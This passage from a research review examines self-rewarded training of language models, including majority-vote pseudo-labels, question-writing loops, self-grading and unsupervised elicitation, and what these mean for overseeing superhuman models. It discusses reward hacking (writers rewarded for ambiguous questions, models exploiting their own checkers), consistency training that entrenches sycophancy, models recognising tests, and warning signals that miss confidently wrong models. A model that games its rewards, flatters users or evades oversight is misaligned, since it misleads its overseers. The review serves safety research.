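The reasoning is that a solver learns most from questions it gets right half the time, because the variance of its reward, *p̂*(1 – *p̂*), is largest there. That works well with an answer key, but with votes *p̂* measures agreement, and a question that splits the vote evenly tends to have an unreliable majority. If answer shares were perfectly calibrated, the selected questions would have a label accuracy between 30% and 70%. The filter discards questions with near-unanimous answers, whose labels are usually the most reliable. It also discards questions with fewer than three matching answers, whose labels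 are probably less reliable than those of the selected questions. Removing the whole filter lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4.

The reward also doesn't depend on why the solver's answers are split. Suppose the writer generates the question "How many whole numbers between 1 and 100 are divisible by 4?" The answer is 25 if "between" includes 100 and 24 if it doesn't. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the writer gets the maximum reward for an easy but badly worded question.

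Two similar methods optimize the question writer less strongly. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) samples four answers to each question and gives the writer the same reward whether two or three match. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't reward question writing. Its model writes new questions by imitating examples, starting from 500 MATH problems, and a program keeps the questions on which 20% to 80% of the answers agree.

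### Four rounds of R-Zero

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, with scores averaged over seven mathematics tests. Two outside models, GPT-4o and Gemini, judged whether the pseudo-labels were correct. In the last two columns, a single model both wrote and answered the questions.

| Round | Label accuracy (GPT-4o) | Label accuracy (Gemini) | Test score | Label accuracy, shared model | Test score, shared model |
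|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 42.6 | | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 46.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| 4 | | 42.2 | 46.5 | 33.8 | 43.9 |

The judges disagree by up to 14 points, so the exact label accuracy is uncertain, but both found a steady decline. The first round brought 84% of the total gain in test scores. The next two rounds added only one point, while label accuracy fell by about 20 points. After the drop in round four, the model still scored four points above its starting level.

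The solver from round one got 59% of the first round's questions right and 47% of the third round's. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder, but unanswerable questions would also lower the solver's accuracy. The untrained model did better on the second round's questions than on the first's, so difficulty didn't rise steadily for every model.

They also doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked when label accuracy was 70.6%, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until label accuracy was 48.8%. However, those figures come from each model's best round. In the round where each model's scores first fell by more than two points, label accuracy was 50.8% for the smallest model, 52.2% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 42.2% for the largest. These accuracies are much closer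 together, so wrong labels remain a plausible cause, though probably not the only one.

### How the questions deteriorate

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on the same model for ten rounds. They measured an average mathematics score that rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three and then fell to 34.6, well below the untrained model's. This is the clearest evidence of accumulated damage in a question-writing loop.

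GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, checked 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The rest had missing conditions, contradictory assumptions or unclear definitions. The agreement filter lowered the share further, as only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid. This implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. An invalid question has no correct pseudo-label, so at most about 28% of the labels kept in that round could have been right.

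To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained the base model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired in the other. The model started at 46.2 and finished at 46.5 with the original questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones, so the invalid questions cancelled nearly all the benefit of training but didn't lower the score. The large fall over ten rounds of the loop suggests that damage builds up from round to round. It could also reflect worse data, since only about 30% of the questions in round five were valid, compared with 60% in this experiment.

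The questions also became repetitive. In a sample from round five, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions. R-Zero's penalty was meant to prevent this, but it groups questions by shared wording and bases each question's penalty on the size of its group. If 40% of a batch is the same problem in 20 different wordings, each question might get a penalty of 0.02 instead of 0.40. In the round-five sample, this method split the most common type into 22 groups.

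*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies another gap in the penalty, which compares questions only within the current batch, so the writer can return to a type that earned high rewards in an earlier round. The paper found that the penalty fell during training while repetition rose, both within and between rounds. Its remedy keeps a memory of past questions and compares questions by the programs that would solve them instead of by their wording. With this remedy, the average score reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with R-Zero's 49.1.

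Li, Huang and colleagues added checks for validity and repetition, and their model reached its best score, 51.9, in round ten. Decline within ten rounds is therefore avoidable. But they first trained the solver on examples labelled by GPT-5.6 Sol to recognise invalid questions, so the improved loop depends on outside supervision.

Some questions become difficult in ways that have little to do with the intended skill. Chen and colleagues show a model's arithmetic questions progressing from 563 + 247 – 189 to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ – 111 in 20 steps, and present this as a rise in difficulty. The answer to the second problem is about 235.69, but the solver dropped the fraction and answered 235. A question like this could split the vote between 235, 235.69 and 236 only because it includes no rounding instructions.

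Questions can deteriorate even without wrong labels. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports this in long runs on formal theorem proving, where a program can check the proofs. It occurred when the question writer's reward depended only on the solver's performance.

### Loops that level off

SeRL ran for six rounds, and accuracy plateaued with no collapse or sign of accumulated error. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.6% to 52.6% on MATH-500 in three rounds and then stayed around 52%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 74.2% to about 76%. The accuracy of the majority answer among 16 samples did not keep improving, so the models had little left to gain from matching their own majority answers.

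It depended on the filter, however. When Fang and colleagues removed the limits on agreement, Llama's accuracy fell to 11.6%, and it gave 0 as the final answer even when its solution was correct, much like the models that collapsed on fixed question sets. The researchers attribute this to questions too hard for the model to answer consistently. The upper limit may matter more, because when a model always answers 0, its answers agree completely and the upper limit excludes the question. Fang and colleagues removed both limits at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one prevents the collapse.

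In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on the questions. Their question writer produces short Python programs, and the solver predicts what they print. A program enters the training set only if it runs twice without error and prints the same output both times. The solver's reward is the share of its 16 answers that agree, so the reward doesn't depend on the true output.

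With the filter and agreement as the reward, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from about 14% to 67%, close to the 71% it reached when rewarded for correct outputs. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under either reward, because many of the programs had no single correct output. In a simpler language with predictable outputs, the model trained without the filter stayed near its starting accuracy of 53% when rewarded for correct answers, but fell to between 18% and 38% when rewarded for agreement. Either bad questions or self-assigned rewards can therefore ruin training.

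Letting through a small share of failed programs harmed training before test scores dropped. When the filter let through 5% of the failed programs, the gap between agreement and accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. When it let through 40%, accuracy on the trained task was almost zero.

Pu and colleagues call a strict filter sufficient for stability, but their runs only partly support this. The runs lasted at most 700 steps of eight questions each, or 5,600 questions, while the majority-vote run on DAPO peaked only after 6,400 to 9,600. Learning also stalled in their runs, and late in training under 1% of the writer's programs entered the training set. The filter uses a Python interpreter to confirm that an answer exists, and most subjects have no equivalent.

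The benefit of training the question writer is less clear. Chen and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication, but they reached 93.4% with a question writer that was kept fixed. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 60.0%, while rewarding only formatting raised it to 55.3%. They report the best score within 100 steps, which would hide any later decline. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, also keep the question writer fixed. They use the solver's scores to select questions and match R-Zero's results in less than half the training time. A fixed writer can't learn to exploit the reward, although selection could still favour badly worded questions.

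### Training on self-assigned grades

Voting needs short answers to compare, so it doesn't suit essays or advice. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) proposed an alternative in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and marks each out of five using a written rubric. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the best-marked response more likely relative to the worst-marked one. The updated model writes and marks the next round's responses. Over three rounds, a large Llama 2 model won more comparisons against a reference model, but its responses also grew longer, and automatic judges tend to favour longer responses.

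Fang and colleagues tested this loop on mathematics, where they could check the outcome. They adapted the rubric, had the models write new questions in each round, and sampled four responses to each. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for this loop and for a related method that picks pairs using correct answers to existing questions.

| Round | Llama-3.2-3B, self-graded | Llama-3.2-3B, correct answers | Qwen2.5-7B, self-graded | Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers |
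|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| 1 | 42.4 | 44.0 | 72.6 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 38.3 | 42.9 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 42.5 | 71.6 | 72.8 |

The self-graded Llama model lost about five points in every round. Part of this decline probably comes from the preference training itself, because Llama also lost a total of five points over three rounds when trained with correct answers. The remaining ten points can't all be attributed to bad grades, because the two methods used different questions and slightly different objectives. Qwen showed no steady decline under either method.

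Llama was a poor grader. Fang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.17 between its grades and correctness, compared with 0.75 for majority votes. They don't report how the similarity changed between rounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether Llama's grading got worse.

The rubric also allows length bias. It awards a fifth point for a well-presented solution that checks its result and possibly offers alternative insights. A longer response can do more of this, and if the grader rewards the extra material, the next round's responses will be longer. The rubric includes an instruction to ignore padding, but the same model writes the responses and applies that instruction.

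Inflated marks do no harm if every response gains equally, because only the order matters. But inflation can also make responses tie at full marks, and then the marks no longer indicate which response to prefer. If four responses each have an independent 30% chance of full marks, all four get them less than 1% of the time. If the chance rises to 90%, all four get them 66% of the time.

Labels can also get worse even if the grader stays just as accurate. Suppose each mark contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If one response is truly two points better than another, the grader ranks them correctly 92% of the time. If training has narrowed the gap to half a point, that figure falls to 64%.

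## What the evidence means for supervising models beyond human competence

A model's own consistency might replace an answer key for questions that even experts cannot judge. If its responses agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong, rewarding agreement should train it towards correct answers that no human knows. He and colleagues write that a main reason for the interest in these methods is the shortage of reliable answers in areas where models match or surpass human experts.

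No experiment has tested this hope directly, because researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they know. The evidence on collapse comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. Applying it to systems that surpass human experts is extrapolation, whether the conclusion is hopeful or not.

The argument against the hope runs as follows:

1. The reward measures which answers the model prefers, and a model can prefer a false answer as consistently as a true one.
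2. Training makes the model more certain of the answers it already prefers.
3. On questions beyond human competence, many of those answers will be wrong, and the mistakes will have common causes.
4. Long training on such a reward can also destroy answers that were right.
5. Without correct answers, nobody can see any of this happening.

If all five claims hold, nobody should rely on self-assigned rewards alone to train models on questions that people cannot check.

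### Consistency fits any coherent viewpoint

A model that answered every medical question like a textbook from 1900 would earn the full majority-vote reward, because its responses to each question would match. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved a similar point about an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS).

CCS looks for knowledge in a model's internal activations. It makes two copies of a yes-or-no question, one ending in "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one in "No" (*x*⁻), and trains a small classifier to give each copy a probability *p* of being true. The training uses no correct answers. It only minimises

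$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when the classifier is certain. Both terms are therefore zero for any classifier with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 – *h*, where *h* is a feature of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of words. The formula gives this classifier the same value as one that identifies the true answer with certainty every time.

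This proves that such classifiers exist, but training might still find the truthful one. Farquhar and colleagues tested that on film reviews, which the classifiers had to sort into positive and negative. When they randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt, accuracy fell to chance, and many classifiers sorted the prompts by the added word. When the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the classifiers predicted Alice's opinion.

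They expect later methods to have the same weakness, because a model that predicts text by many people has to represent what those people believe, and each person's beliefs can be consistent. The experiments concern classifiers on activations, so they don't show what a majority vote would do. But the logical point still applies to voting, because any model that always gives the same answer to a question gets the maximum vote reward.

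For questions beyond human competence, the most worrying possibility may be that self-rewarded training favours what a human expert would say over the truth. Expert opinions are fairly consistent and common in training text, so training could reinforce them even where experts are wrong. This is extrapolation, since nobody has shown that it happens.

### Drawing out what a model already knows

The best evidence for the hope comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), marks a whole set of statements as true or false without any correct labels. It searches for the labels *y<sub>i</sub>* of statements *x<sub>i</sub>* that maximise

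$$\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled statements}\big)-\text{number of contradictions},$$

where *P* comes from a pretrained model and α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it can if they all follow one concept it has learned. The contradictions are simple ones, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. Finally, the model trains on the labels it has produced.

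The table shows accuracy in percent for pretrained Llama models. The CCS scores are the best across the model's layers.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to GSM8K problems | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 79.7 | Not reported |

The TruthfulQA result is important because the questions are about popular misconceptions. A widespread false belief is a coherent viewpoint that the method could have favored, but with a 70-billion-parameter model it mostly didn't. The 8-billion-parameter model did moderately worse than the same model trained on correct labels.

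On the blog posts, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that people lack. However, the model already had this ability from pretraining. Wen and colleagues could measure it only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

The researchers also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on mathematics and code. A reward model built for Anthropic's commercial training scored both assistants, so the comparison shows agreement with existing standards, not performance beyond them.

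Unlike in self-rewarded training, the pretrained model that scores the labels in ICM never changes during the search, so growing certainty cannot distort later labels. But ICM still needs its rule against contradictions to prevent a familiar shortcut. Without that rule, the search on one dataset almost always gave every example the same label.

ICM also fails when the concept is not salient to the model. When Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better, ICM did no better than guessing.

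Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that accounts for both the successes and this failure. They define coherence as the joint log-probability of a model's answers to all questions, and argue that the real supervision comes from pretraining. Of the complexity penalties they consider, the one with the best worst-case guarantee uses the available model closest to the process that produced the true data, which in practice is the pretrained model. But the guarantee assumes some labelled examples and becomes uninformative as their number approaches zero. The case with no labels rests on a conjecture.

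For questions beyond human competence, supervision depends on how well pretraining on mostly human text approximates answers that no human has written. My guess is that it might do so well when an answer follows from facts that people have recorded but never combined. I would also guess that when the recorded facts are wrong, coherence offers no obvious way to correct them.

Later stress tests were less encouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tested several methods, including one related to ICM that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. On political statements rated by fact-checkers, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy when the prompt asked whether it was factually correct. In arithmetic, a note that a character agreed with one of two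 solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over ten percentage points.

The paper also mixed arithmetic with political opinions that have no correct answer, and the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the arithmetic. This matters because some questions beyond human competence may have no definite answer. None of these tests involved fine-tuning a model, so they show that the labels can go wrong but not what training on them would do.

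### Certainty without collapse

The evidence firmly supports the claim that training makes a model more certain of its existing preferences on questions it sees repeatedly, as in the single-letter experiments of Hwang and colleagues. The support is weaker for new questions, because majority-vote training corrected some wrong majorities on the problems Wilson and colleagues held out.

Long training doesn't destroy right answers in every version of the method. Small changes, such as fixed pseudo-labels, kept training stable for as long as researchers tested them. A careful developer might therefore avoid collapse in a larger model too, though no one has shown this.

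Even if self-rewarded training avoided collapse, the model would keep its wrong majority answers and become more certain of them. This could be worse for oversight than collapse. Anyone can see that a model is broken if it answers 1 to every question, but a model that confidently gives a different, plausible wrong answer to each question looks just like one that is right.

### Whether the mistakes have common causes

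Wrong votes mostly cancel out only if the mistakes are unrelated, like slips in arithmetic. Defenders of self-rewarded training can point to the gradient measurements of Wilson and colleagues, where wrong votes did mostly cancel out, but on questions beyond human competence the mistakes might come from shared sources, such as a false assumption throughout a field's literature. No one has measured whether they do, and this may be the most important unknown in the argument.

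Some evidence on shared tendencies comes from Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to have a particular fault. They then applied seven methods that train a model to be more consistent, some of which fine-tune the model on its own selected or revised responses. For those fine-tuning methods, the table shows how often the fault became less common in the models with up to 20 billion parameters.

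| Fault | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training on bad advice | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in a task's scoring | 63% |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews | 50% |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer (sycophancy) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is coherent. The sycophantic responses followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely. The method closest to a confidence reward picked whichever of three responses had the highest average log-probability. Sycophancy decreased in only 15% of its runs.

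Two results complicate this explanation. Selecting responses with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy, so self-consistency is not the only possible cause. Among the Llama models compared, sycophancy rose by an average of about 20 percentage points in the base versions but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned ones. The faults were also artificial, and the models went through fine-tuning instead of repeated reinforcement learning. Expecting the same of a long self-rewarded run is therefore extrapolation, especially for a superhuman system.

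### Consistency across related questions

A majority vote compares answers to one question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for basing rewards on how a model's answers to related questions fit together. For example, a model should give the same answer to a question whatever opinion the user expresses, and if it accepts a fact, it should change every answer that depends on that fact.

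Comparing a model's answers to related questions can expose mistakes that a vote would reinforce. Suppose a model gives 41 as the number of whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6, because it counts those divisible by both twice. Asked how many are divisible by neither, it might correctly answer 67. The two answers should add up to 100 but add up to 108, so at least one is wrong. But if the model gets its second answer by subtracting 41 from 100, it gives 59, and the comparison misses the error because the two wrong answers add up to 100. Asking more related questions would make it harder for wrong answers to remain consistent. But the objection of Farquhar and colleagues still applies, because a false viewpoint can be consistent across many questions.

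The position paper by Pres and colleagues does not recommend self-consistency as the only training signal, because a model could pass a consistency test with useless answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest combining consistency with ordinary training on correct data or rewards, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. They also note that training a model to predict its own accuracy requires correct answers from an outside source.

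In an appendix, they discuss the more speculative risk that strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when people are testing it. They argue, however, that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately should be easier to oversee. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

### When checking is easier than answering

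Another approach is to reward a model for answers that pass its own check. This helps if the model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and measure it as the gain in accuracy from using the model's own verdicts to choose among its answers.

Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and, when checking its answers, accepts 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 63% are right, so the gap between the accuracy of its accepted answers and that of all its answers is 33 percentage points. If it accepts 80% of both, 30% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is zero. If a misconception makes it accept wrong answers more readily than right ones, the gap is negative and training on its verdicts does harm.

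*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured this gap in models of that time. For small models such as Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of checking. For medium-sized and large models, it was always positive when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. With some methods, the gap relative to the model's accuracy also grew steadily with pretraining compute. If that trend continued, stronger models would be better able to train on their own verdicts. But the measurements come from questions with known answers, so the trend may not hold for questions beyond human competence.

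He and his colleagues tested the idea on Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and reaches a target. With 4, 7 and 25 and a target of 53, one solution is 4 × 7 + 25. Checking it takes one multiplication and one addition, but finding it can require searching up to 192 ways of ordering, bracketing and combining the three numbers. With four numbers, there are up to 7,680 ways.

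Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. After writing an expression, the model received a second prompt with the expression, the given numbers, the target and the rules, and replied "True" or "False". Both models reached higher accuracy on new puzzles with this judgement as the reward than with the length-normalised log-probability. The experiment did not test a majority vote, which would suit the task poorly because several expressions can reach the same target.

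The self-verification reward came from the model's own judgment, without a reference solution. The paper is not entirely clear about this, because it mentions a "ground truth scoring function" that determines whether an expression reaches the target. If that function had supplied the reward, reward accuracy would have been 100% throughout, but it dropped around step 200 before settling above 50%. A separate run also used the function's output as its reward. In the self-verification run, the function presumably only measured the results.

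In this example, which He and colleagues present as an external reward, only the rules of the puzzle are external. The model still does the checking and can make mistakes. They interpret the drop around step 200 as the model trying to exploit its own checker. The later recovery doesn't prove that the checker improved, because even a checker that accepts everything becomes more accurate as more of the expressions are right. The steady rise in correct solutions is better evidence that the checker's verdicts were useful.

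The result also depended on the wording of the checking prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with a strict, detailed prompt but not with a shorter one. Its instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to over 80%. If nobody could check the answers, people would have no direct way to tell which prompt works.

Countdown is a favourable case because every solution can be checked quickly and completely. The experiment gives no evidence on whether a superhuman model would find it easier to check a medical theory or a long-term economic plan than to invent one.

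### Where outside checks exist

An outside check avoids the problem of a model judging itself. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, however advanced the proof is. Tests can compare a program's output with the required output. A computer can check a proposed integral by evaluating it at many points, and a simulator can test some engineering designs. As He and colleagues point out, such checks do not become less reliable as the model improves. They can therefore supervise a model that is better than any human at producing proofs or programs.

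Proof checkers, tests and simulators still leave some of the supervision to people. A proof checker confirms that a formal statement is true, but not that it expresses the question someone meant to ask. Tests cover only the inputs they include. A simulator can differ from the real world, and a capable model might learn to exploit the difference.

Many important questions have no outside check on a model's answer, such as what caused a historical event, what a policy's long-term effects will be, or whether another AI system's plan is safe. Forecasts can be checked, but the result can arrive years too late. Some methods that He and colleagues describe reward a model for predicting existing text, which supplies an almost unlimited number of answers from outside the model. But where the people who wrote that text were wrong, these methods can reward the model for repeating their mistakes.

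These are also the questions for which self-assigned rewards would be most valuable. The areas with good outside checks need them least.

### Warning signs that need no labels

Several measurements can reveal collapse without labels when a model has started to give the same answer to every question. They are much less useful if the model settles on a different wrong answer to each question. The middle column of the table summarises what happened in majority-vote runs. The last column gives what one would expect in the second case, which researchers have hardly studied.

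| Measurement | One answer to every question | A different wrong answer to each question |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct final answers in a batch | Falls towards one | Little change |
| Agreement among responses | Rises towards 100% | Rises towards 100%, as with right answers |
| Policy entropy | Rose in some runs and fell in others | Gives no clear signal |
| Average KL divergence from the starting model | Jumped in one collapse, stayed low in another | Can stay low |
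| Coherence of the written reasoning | Lost in one collapse, kept in another | Can stay normal |

The flip rate has the same weakness as agreement, and the Model Collapse Step requires an answer key.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, suggests watching how a model works instead of how much reward it gets. In some of its runs, the number of turns a model took per task became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. The paper recommends treating a turn count above about 1.5 times the usual number as a warning. Such signs would matter more in self-rewarded training, where the reward may never fall. But those runs did not involve self-rewarded training, and a model that settles on wrong answers need not behave erratically.

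None of the studies discussed here tested a warning sign on questions where the majority was confidently wrong from the start. The closest experiment is He and colleagues' run on 32 problems with wrong initial majorities. The vote reward and the scores on other tests both rose, so a developer without labels would have seen only improvement.

An alarm based only on the votes is unlikely to work. In the single-question theory, right and wrong majorities with the same initial vote shares produce the same pattern of votes on average. A working alarm would need other information, such as the content of the reasoning, answers to related questions or an outside check. To test a proposed alarm fairly, researchers could train on two sets of questions with matching initial vote shares, one with right majorities and one with wrong ones, and see whether the alarm can tell the sets apart without the answer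 key.

A few correct labels might do much to limit collapse if people knew which questions to use them on. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that replacing some wrong pseudo-labels with correct answers made collapse much less severe. However, its best method for choosing those questions used the correct answers. In the collapse experiments, even the simpler methods chose only among questions whose pseudo-labels were known to be wrong. On questions beyond human competence, people would not know which pseudo-labels were wrong or what the correct answers were.

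People can still label easier questions. A developer could mix these into training and stop when accuracy on them falls, much as Shafayat and colleagues did with 1% of their mathematics problems. *Three Concrete Challenges* offers some support for relying on easier labels. One of its tests was to spot malicious computer commands after seeing almost only safe ones. A classifier trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger separated malicious from safe commands with an AUROC of 0.87 when it used a 70-billion-parameter model, while no label-free method exceeded 0.75. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. Tracking accuracy on easier questions would catch a general decline in ability, but it could miss a model that stays accurate on everything people can check and becomes confidently wrong on the rest.
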